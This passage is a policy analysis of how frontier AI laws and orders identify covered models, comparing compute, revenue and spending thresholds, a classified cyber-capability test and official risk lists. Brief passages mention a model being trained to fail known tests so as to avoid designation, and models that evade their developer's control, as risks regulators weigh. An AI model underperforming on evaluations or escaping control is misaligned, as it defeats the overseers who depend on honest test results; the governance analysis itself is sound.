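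Companies also build on one another's models. A start-up might download an open-weight model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and fine-tune it with another 10²⁴. In the California text that AGORA reproduces, the total includes the original run, so the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who has themselves used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, so the start-up probably has no duties. The federal wording is looser, which makes it easier to argue that the start-up has trained a frontier model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

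The EU and American thresholds also have different legal effects. In the EU, training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption, but the developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The American texts define covered models by the number, so a developer above 10²⁶ FLOP cannot exempt its model by arguing that it is harmless, and officials cannot add a dangerous model trained with less compute.

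### Revenue, spending and the three federal tiers

California places fairly light duties on developers whose models pass the compute threshold. Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the law defines using specific numbers of casualties and amounts of damage.

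The heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in the report on each model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain what they do. The New York State Senate text uses the same revenue threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

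The first federal draft, from June 2026, also set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). By July, Obernolte and Trahan had split the draft into separate bills. The one on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, has three tiers instead, and the upper two depend on both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months.

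| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; commission a yearly independent audit; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use |
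| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The yearly audit checks whether a large developer has followed its own framework, which could be weak. A licensed organisation must also judge whether a very large developer's framework is good enough, and report at least every six months. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which will be much harder to assess than compliance with a written policy.

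The state and federal tests can give quite different results. Each of the four hypothetical developers below has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Developer | Revenue last year | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch, a start-up with some customers | $60 million | $100 million | $3 billion | Frontier | Large |
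| Maple, a laboratory with no product | None | None | $4 billion | Frontier | Frontier |
| Oak, a retailer that trained one model | $20 billion | $55 billion | $600 million | Large | Frontier |
| Pine, a leading AI company | $15 billion | $25 billion | $40 billion | Large | Very large |

The federal test seems better for Larch and Oak, because spending on AI is a better measure of a company's AI work than total sales. Neither test works well for Maple, which has spent more than Larch but stays in the lowest tier because it has no revenue. If Maple uses its model only in its own laboratory, it doesn't even have to publish the basic report, since that duty begins when a developer makes a model available to others. It would still have to report incidents. Companies like Maple are plausible, since investors have funded laboratories that plan to do years of research before selling anything. Congress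 could close this gap by dropping the revenue condition for the large tier.

In the bill's text in the U.S. House of Representatives, compute determines whether a company is covered, and revenue and spending determine its tier. Neither depends on a capability test. The bill's announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), also describes requirements that depend on the developer's size. However, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) says the bill would set obligations "according to what a system can do".

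A model's capability matters only if its developer is already covered. A large developer's framework must include thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, uses capability to determine what it covers.

The bill would also allow the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not to lower them. The Under Secretary would have to consider efficiency gains in algorithms and hardware when setting them. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the compute threshold, because more companies will pass it with ordinary models. Better algorithms may be a reason to lower it, because a dangerous model will take less compute to train, but only Congress could do that. California's Department of Technology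 must review the state's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It can recommend a change in either direction, but the legislature has to enact it.

Trahan released a summary of her rewritten bill on 19 November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. The July text is therefore the only full published version of the tiers, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, Trahan would have to reintroduce the bill in a House with a Democratic majority, where a version without Obernolte's support would have a better chance than it has now.

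### How well compute identifies dangerous models

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers in AI governance, make the main case for using training compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They consider it the best available first filter for finding general-purpose models that deserve a closer look. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Developers can estimate the amount of compute before training, and outsiders can check the estimate. Adding up operations is also much cheaper than running a full set of safety tests on every new model.

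A high threshold also excludes most small companies. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A developer would then need about 69 million chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, which would cost nearly $140 million. Few university departments or young companies could exceed the threshold by accident. This probably explains why California and New York could drop the $100 million cost test without covering many more developers.

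Heim and Koessler do not think compute should decide what a developer has to do about risk. In their scheme, passing the threshold leads to notification and testing, and the test results inform the choice of safeguards. California's law is broadly consistent with this. Its compute threshold leads mainly to disclosure, and the factors for its yearly review include whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify their coverage.

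Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, takes the opposite view in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to reduce risk. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, had overtaken a year later. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10²³ for the Llama model, roughly a fifth as much.

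This kind of improvement has been fairly steady. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months. A developer could then match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using 10²⁵, well below the American threshold. The plausible range for each halving is five to fourteen months, but even at fourteen months the tenfold fall would take less than four years.

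A different problem is that training compute excludes the compute used when people run a model. Many recent models reason at length before answering, and they often do better when they generate more text. If Hazel writes a thousand tokens before answering, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If it writes a million, it uses a thousand times as much and may solve problems it would otherwise fail. A model below the threshold could therefore outperform one above it because its user can pay for more computation. The effect is limited because models learn to use long reasoning mostly through reinforcement learning, which does count as training compute.

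I would expect fixed thresholds to miss more dangerous models over time, but they will also cover more models in total.

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, but only a few above 10²⁶, such as xAI's Grok 3. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and between 45 and 148 will exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶. For a threshold that instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the paper's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year.

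Whether a moving or a fixed threshold is better depends on the purpose of the law. A moving threshold suits a regulator that wants to watch the newest models and has staff to examine only a dozen or so each year. But, like the British definition, it would drop older models whether or not they had become safe, while a fixed threshold would continue to cover them. Neither threshold covers a dangerous model trained with little compute. To cover such models, a regulator needs the power to designate them individually, as the European Commission can.

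Hooker and the two governance researchers disagree less about the facts than about how much a missed model matters. If the government can still learn about a model below the threshold through testing or incident reports, compute only has to be a rough first filter. In the United States those other routes are weak. California's law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models but does not require it, and a company that has never passed 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the law. In its findings, as reproduced by AGORA, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

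### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, propose that regulation focus mainly on the company. A developer's duties would depend on features such as how much it spends on AI research and development. Financial regulation works partly this way, since a large bank faces requirements that cover its whole business as well as rules for particular products.

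One advantage of regulating companies rather than individual models is that many serious risks depend on how a company operates. Poor security can let thieves copy the weights of any of its models. A company may also give an unreleased model wide access to its own computer systems, or change a released model every few weeks. Rules for each model would require the company to keep deciding which version is new enough to need another assessment, whereas a rule for the company can require good security and internal controls throughout.

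A spending test also avoids most of the arguments about what counts as training, because money spent on synthetic data, failed experiments and reinforcement learning counts however the work is classified. A hypothetical company that spent $12 billion on ten models, each taking 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have no duties under any of the American texts because none of its models would qualify as a frontier model. Under a spending test, it would be among the first companies covered.

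Spending is a poor guide to danger when a small company is unusually efficient or copies a larger one, so a rule that covered only big spenders would miss such companies. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a thirtieth of the compute set by the American threshold, and it competed with leading models when it was released. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, because a small company's release can spread as widely as a large one's, and the company may not have the staff to test it well.

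A spending test also creates accounting disputes. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on AI development, training, modification, security and evaluation. A company with several businesses would have to decide how much of a shared data centre's cost to include, and it could have good reason to choose a low figure. Because security and evaluation count, a company just below $1 billion could move into a higher tier by spending more on safety. The sums are probably too small to influence many decisions, but Congress could easily exclude those two items.

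The American texts combine the two approaches, using compute to determine whether a company is covered and size to determine how much it has to do. This keeps the burden on small developers low, but a company that falls below either threshold avoids the strongest duties. An alternative would be to cover any company that passes either a compute threshold or a high spending threshold. This would bring in the company with ten models just below the compute threshold, and also Maple, the laboratory with no revenue. It would still miss small developers of distilled models, and covering them seems to require a power of designation.

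The rewrite of the FRONTIER Act may move further towards regulating companies. According to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, it would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Auditors would have to examine how a laboratory runs its research, including how much of the work AI systems do and who checks the results. They could learn very little about this from the training compute of any single model.

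## The American executive order: a classified test of cyber capability

Executive Order 14409 identifies models by how well they can carry out cyber-attacks, regardless of their training compute or their developer's revenue. The government has published neither the classified test nor the framework that sets out how developers take part.

### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments until 1 August 2026 to set up the scheme: the Treasury; the Department of Defense, acting through the NSA; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks.

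The departments had to build and maintain a classified benchmarking process (a set of tests and a way to score them) for "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes the word "maintain" to mean that the test will change as models improve. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to.

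The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA and White House advisers. Grammatically, the phrase refers to setting the threshold, but Cooley and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) read it as also covering the designation of individual models. The Federation objects that one official then both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

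The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Suppose a company is training Rowan, a hypothetical model that seems very good at hacking. The company can ask the government whether Rowan is likely to qualify. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing Rowan to "other trusted partners", which the company and the government choose together. These might include a bank or a power company, which would use Rowan to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before criminals have a similar model.

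The order's 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no minimum length for the review and no interval between the partners' access and the public's. It also doesn't specify when the 30 days start or what happens if officials need longer. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, AI governance consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) thinks these gaps have already mattered, and points to the two weeks in which OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to a restricted group. She wants a fixed time limit, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

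Order 14409's ban on mandatory licensing applies only to "this section", so it does not limit the government's powers under other laws. According to De Mooy, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026. A developer can't use Order 14409 to challenge a designation in court because, under its final section, the order creates no enforceable rights.

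The order does not define "frontier model". The phrase appears in the title of section 3 and in the licensing clause, which treats frontier models as one kind of AI model. "Covered frontier model" has no public definition beyond the reference to a classified threshold. The Congressional Research Service raised this gap with Congress in July. The benchmark applies to "AI models" in general, so a specialised hacking model could in principle qualify, whereas the British definition covers only general-purpose models. A model that led the world in biology but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

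The designation also identifies models that defenders should have. Under Section 2 of the order, CISA must help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get covered frontier models where appropriate. The cyber capability that leads the NSA to examine a model might therefore also make it useful to a hospital.

### The unpublished framework

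On 3 August 2026, the White House said it had completed the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In comments on a draft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had asked the government not to interfere with developers' A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model. The White House agreed, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

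Officials met a larger group of companies the next day and told them that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The order contains no such exemption. The exemption may make little difference for Chinese developers, who were unlikely to volunteer their models to an American intelligence agency, but it also covers American open-weight models. Reviewing those before release would be especially useful because the developer can't recall the weights afterwards. In The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said that a voluntary scheme limited to closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

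Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the organisation's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, without oversight from Congress. The complaint overstates the government's formal power, since a company may decline to take part. But Campus Technology points out that the government has other ways to press a company, including federal contracts, research funding and export controls.

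On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter and its list of 30 documents, which total 60 pages. They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July and a seven-page draft of an executive order from May. Bot Mutiny is a small news site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, which came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

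The other 28 documents are notices to AI companies, almost all sent by email, naming the trusted partners the government has cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, so officials were apparently approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework. De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish such criteria, based on what an organisation does.

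The reasons for withholding the framework have also changed. In August, a White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" something to everyone. In October, the government withheld the seven-page document partly under the exemption for classified national security information. The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions.

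No official version had appeared by early December 2026. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director who had put the order into effect, lost his job in November. Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, is to succeed him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the separate White House accord and set dates for their internal controls and audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which reports nothing about the framework.

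### How a capability threshold works and fails

To set a capability threshold, officials choose a dangerous task, decide how well a model must do it to cause concern, and specify how to run the test. The NSA's choices are secret, but AISI has published results that show how much such choices matter. One of its tests uses a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic had released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a restricted group because it was so good at finding software flaws. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, and a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 in May.

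Suppose a rule covered any model that completes the range in at least half of its runs. On these scores it would cover the May version but not the April one. Ten runs are too few to support that distinction. If a model has the same chance p of completing each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of exactly k completions in n runs is:

P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For a model whose true success rate is exactly 50%, the formula gives a 17% chance of completing three or fewer of ten runs and a 38% chance of completing six or more. A single model could easily have produced either of AISI's results.

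The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with a result, runs from about 7% to 65% for the April version and from about 26% to 88% for the May version. A model with a true success rate at the bottom of the April range would complete three or more runs only 2.5% of the time, and one at the top would complete three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The two intervals overlap widely, and both include 50%. The newer version may well be better, but these runs don't establish it. If the two versions were equally capable and completed nine of the 20 runs between them, their scores would differ by at least three about 37% of the time.

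More runs would reduce this problem, as the table shows for a rule that covers any model completing at least half of its runs.

| True success rate | Chance of being covered after 10 runs | Chance of being covered after 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Even 100 runs can't show whether a model very close to the threshold is above or below it, and long simulated attacks use a lot of computing. Officials therefore also have to decide how to treat uncertain results. They could cover every model whose 95% interval extends above 50%, in which case two completions in ten runs would be enough, or only models whose whole interval is above 50%, which would require nine. The published threshold would be "half of runs" under either rule, but both of AISI's results would lead to coverage under the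 first and neither would under the second.

The 50% threshold is also arbitrary. An attacker may need only one success, and a model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. But attackers can't always try again, because a failed attempt may alert the people defending the network. The right threshold depends partly on how good those defenders are, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

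The score also depends on elicitation, in which evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability by giving it, for example, better instructions, hacking tools, more time or extra training. A small improvement in reliability can have a large effect when the task has many steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed each one 96.3% of the time would complete the range in about 30% of runs. At 98.4% per step, it would do so in about 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty, but the arithmetic suggests that a modest change in tools could move a model over the threshold. A test therefore shows the minimum a model can do, and users may find better methods after its release. The model may also improve between the test and the release, since the order lets developers submit models still under development.

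The choice of task matters just as much, because a network-attack range measures whether a model can carry out a long intrusion but not whether it can find new weaknesses in encryption. On 2 December 2026, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said that American developers had recently disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. A model could be excellent at finding such weaknesses and still fail the range because it handles ordinary network tools badly. Officials could add a cryptography test, but they would then have to decide whether success in either field is enough.

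Testers must also choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Many developers train models to refuse requests for help with hacking, and use separate programs to block requests that get through. A test with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could do, while a test with them off measures what someone could do after stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards. A threshold for deciding which models need protection should use results from tests with the safeguards off. Otherwise a developer could avoid the designation by adding a filter, and officials would have no reason to check how well the filter worked. Both kinds of results are useful for decisions about public release.

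### The dispute over secrecy

Few critics want the NSA to publish its test questions. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to review, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides. She points to American export controls, under which the government has for decades published the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds above which restrictions apply, while keeping its own assessment methods secret. She also suggests a public threshold for compute or capability as a first screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

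Developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria, as the law firm Ropes & Gray points out. They also have no chance to comment on the criteria, as they usually would when an American agency sets a standard. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out. Before the August meeting, Semafor noted that companies without a briefing could find it hard to decide whether to opt in.

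The case for secrecy is that a published test could help attackers. Campus Technology concedes that criminals could use detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking to evaluate and improve their own systems. A developer who knew the tasks could also train a model to do them badly and so avoid designation. The threshold might be sensitive too, since it could hint at what the NSA thinks government networks can withstand.

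Cairncross made a different argument in August, when he said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after the government adopted it. This is a reason to revise thresholds often, but it doesn't justify hiding them, because officials could publish each new one.

Critics underrate a weakness in the comparison with export controls. Anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, but a hacking score means little without details of the test that produced it. Two 32-step ranges may differ greatly in difficulty. A published rule would have to describe the type of attack, the tools and time allowed, the number of runs and whether safeguards were off. Developers could then build a similar range and estimate how close their models were to the threshold. These estimates would be rough, and some would be wrong for models near the threshold, but developers could plan much better than they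 can now. AISI's results show that a government body can publish the length of an attack and a model's success rate without giving away the solution.

The worry about gaming applies most to the test's tasks and much less to other information. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long each review took and what it decided, none of which would help a developer cheat. Five Democratic senators asked in August who would make the decisions, whether independent experts would take part and how developers could appeal, and offered to receive any sensitive details in a classified annex. The Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. This would add time and cost but provide an outside check without publishing anything about the test.

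Naming designated models would tell users which ones the government considers unusually capable. It could also advertise good hacking tools, but developers often announce these capabilities themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos, so a list would seldom tell criminals much. The public has also lost another source of evidence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped.

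### What an ally can align with

American allies had been waiting to see the framework, according to Axios. Britain can't adopt the American threshold without seeing it. The NSA might share it privately with GCHQ, its British counterpart, since the two agencies have exchanged intelligence for decades. But Parliament could hardly put a classified threshold in a public statute, and a company fined for exceeding a threshold it wasn't allowed to see would have good grounds to object.

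Britain could instead accept the results and apply its own rules to any model that the NSA designates. Britain would not need its own test, but the United States would have to disclose its designations. Britain would also be relying on a foreign intelligence agency whose reasons it couldn't check, and it would get no help with open-weight models or with developers who stay out of the American scheme. Ropes & Gray expects some developers outside the United States to hesitate before giving their models to the NSA, and thinks those developers' governments may object.

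A more practical approach would be for the two governments to agree on how to test. They could use the same number of runs, the same rules on tools and time, and the same position on safeguards, while keeping their own tasks secret. If AISI also tested the models that the NSA had assessed, it could estimate the American threshold from the results. For example, if the NSA had designated every model that completed more than 40% of AISI's runs and none that completed fewer than 20%, the threshold would probably correspond to a score between those figures. The estimate would be rough, because only a few models a year come close to such a threshold and each score is uncertain. The method also works only if the US government shares the designations and AISI gets access to the models.

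The statement on cryptography shows what an ally may get without such an arrangement. The three agencies concluded that the new discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat and urged industry to upgrade its systems faster, but they did not name the affected cryptography. A British bank can act on the advice, but AISI can't use the statement to repeat the assessment or decide whether another model has the same ability.

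## Which risks are treated as distinctive of frontier models

Order 14409 covers one danger, a model's ability to carry out cyber-attacks. Almost every other official text on frontier AI adds chemical and biological weapons, and many add the loss of human control over a model. The early British lists also included disinformation and bias. Most later lists leave out bias, and only some include disinformation.

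### What makes a risk distinctive

A risk is distinctive of frontier models if it arises from high general capability and the models add to what people could already do. Discrimination in hiring fails the first condition because a program that ranks job applicants can be unfair whether it uses a leading model or a simple points system. The EU's AI Act includes the first condition in law by requiring a "systemic risk" to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

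The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, the discussion paper written for the Bletchley summit, applied a similar condition to whole programs. It left out AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and the image generator DALL·E 3 because neither can do a wide enough variety of tasks.

The second condition concerns marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An analyst names a specific threat, works out how large it is without the model and how well existing defences deal with it, and then looks for evidence that the model makes it worse. They found that research on misuse had often skipped some of these steps, which partly explains why experts disagreed so much about misuse.

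A simple formula shows what the analyst has to estimate:

M = (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀) × H

M is the expected marginal harm per year, N is the number of people who attempt something, p is their chance of success, and H is the harm from each success. The subscript 0 means without the model and 1 means with it. Suppose 200 people a year attempt a crime and 1% succeed, which gives two successes. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, there are six. If another 200 people also try because the crime now looks easier, there are twelve. Most tests of models measure only the change in p. For biological weapons, H could be enormous, so even a small change in N or p would matter.

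The choice of baseline also matters. If five successive models each raise the success rate by a fifth over the previous model, each step looks minor, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.5. Comparing the latest model with life before AI would show the whole increase. Comparing it with the previous model is still right for some decisions, because withholding a new model achieves little if criminals can get nearly the same help from an old one.

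### Where the official lists agree and differ

The table compares the dangers each text attaches to frontier models. Besides the Bletchley Declaration, it includes two international texts. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that helps developers comply with the AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, is a scientific review by more than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The entries for AISI and CAISI are the priorities ministers announced when they renamed the two bodies in 2025.

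| Text | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyber-attack | Loss of control | Disinformation or manipulation | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a disputed risk | Yes | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for AI in general | Only for AI in general |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Biotechnology" | Yes | Yes | Disinformation | Only for AI in general |
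| AISI, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Excluded |
| CAISI, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Only foreign influence through rivals' AI | Not listed |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Manipulation | Not among the four named risks |
| California and New York laws | Yes | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No chapter of its own |
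| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The United Kingdom and the United States both treat cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons as distinctive risks of frontier models. President Biden's order gave an influential list of risks in its definition of a dual-use foundation model, which it described as one that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. For example, such a model might make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate the search for software flaws and the attacks that use them, or evade human control through deception. The definition, which the think tank CNAS (2023) reproduced, introduces these examples with "such as", so other dangers could also have counted.

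Governments have been less sure about loss of control. The discussion paper called it "hypothetical and hotly disputed" as a catastrophic risk, because some experts doubted that highly capable general-purpose agents would ever exist. It added that such an agent could do catastrophic damage only if it had or gained control over important systems, such as military or financial ones. A week later, the UK government and the other signatories at Bletchley agreed on the milder phrase "unintended issues of control". The 2025 announcements about AISI and CAISI don't mention the subject, although AISI continued to research it and US agencies returned to it in their October 2026 guidance on control incidents.

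The EU Code lists manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess, and defines it as the deliberate distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do. No American statute has an equivalent, probably in part because a rule about persuasion would soon conflict with constitutional protection for speech.

It is also unclear how far manipulation depends on frontier capability. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models discuss politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Further training for persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had more effect than model size. A campaign with modest resources could therefore get much of this persuasive power from a model well behind the frontier. On this evidence,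 manipulation only weakly meets the first condition.

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) named fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation as harms of irresponsible AI use in general, but left them out of its definition of a dual-use model. After President Trump revoked the order, his *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The removal was a political decision about the harms themselves and was unrelated to whether frontier models make them worse.

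Britain changed the scope of its institute. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, had promised in 2023 that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent. In a letter to a Commons committee, Peter Kyle confirmed that the renamed institute would leave bias to others (UK Parliament, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). AISI's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's account is compatible with Sunak's if the institute had a wide official remit but mostly hired people to work on a narrower one.

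AISI's current priorities don't follow the two conditions closely either. They include fraud and child sexual abuse, which criminals can commit with cheap or specialised tools. Image generators are the obvious tools for making abuse images, but the 2023 paper placed an image generator outside frontier AI. The phrase ministers used in 2025, "serious risks with security implications", describes the list better than "risks distinctive of frontier models".

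### What counts as a catastrophe in American law

California's SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

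- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyber-attack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's law, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition almost word for word. The act that the legislature passed in 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendment replaced this definition. An earlier draft of SB 53 also set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. California's legislative findings don't explain why the threshold was set at 50. The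 lower threshold covers more risks, but most of the scenarios that worry legislators would exceed either one.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, keeps the casualty and damage figures but changes several details in the definitions of catastrophic risk and of the critical safety incidents that developers must report.

| Provision | California and New York | FRONTIER Act |
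|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level" help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help that is "not publicly available" with the same weapons or a cyber weapon |
| Theft of weights as a reportable incident | Only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury | Always |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | Only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury | Always |

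The first row changes the baseline for marginal risk. All three texts exclude information only if the public can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Suppose an open-weight model already gives useful advice about one stage of making a chemical weapon, and a new model gives the same advice. Under the state laws, the new model's developer can't rely on the exclusion, because the existing source is a foundation model. Under the federal bill, the developer could argue that the help is publicly available and so falls outside the weapons clause. As open-weight models improved, that argument would excuse increasingly dangerous help. Congress could prevent this by adding "other than from a foundation model" to the weapons clause.

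The federal bill is clearer on cyber-attacks than the state definitions are. A criminal might use a model to write malicious software, direct the attack himself and cause $3 billion of damage. Read literally, the state definitions don't cover this, because a human was overseeing the model throughout. The federal bill could cover it as help with a cyber weapon, though it doesn't define that term. Since most attackers will want to stay in charge of their attacks, the state wording may miss the more common case.

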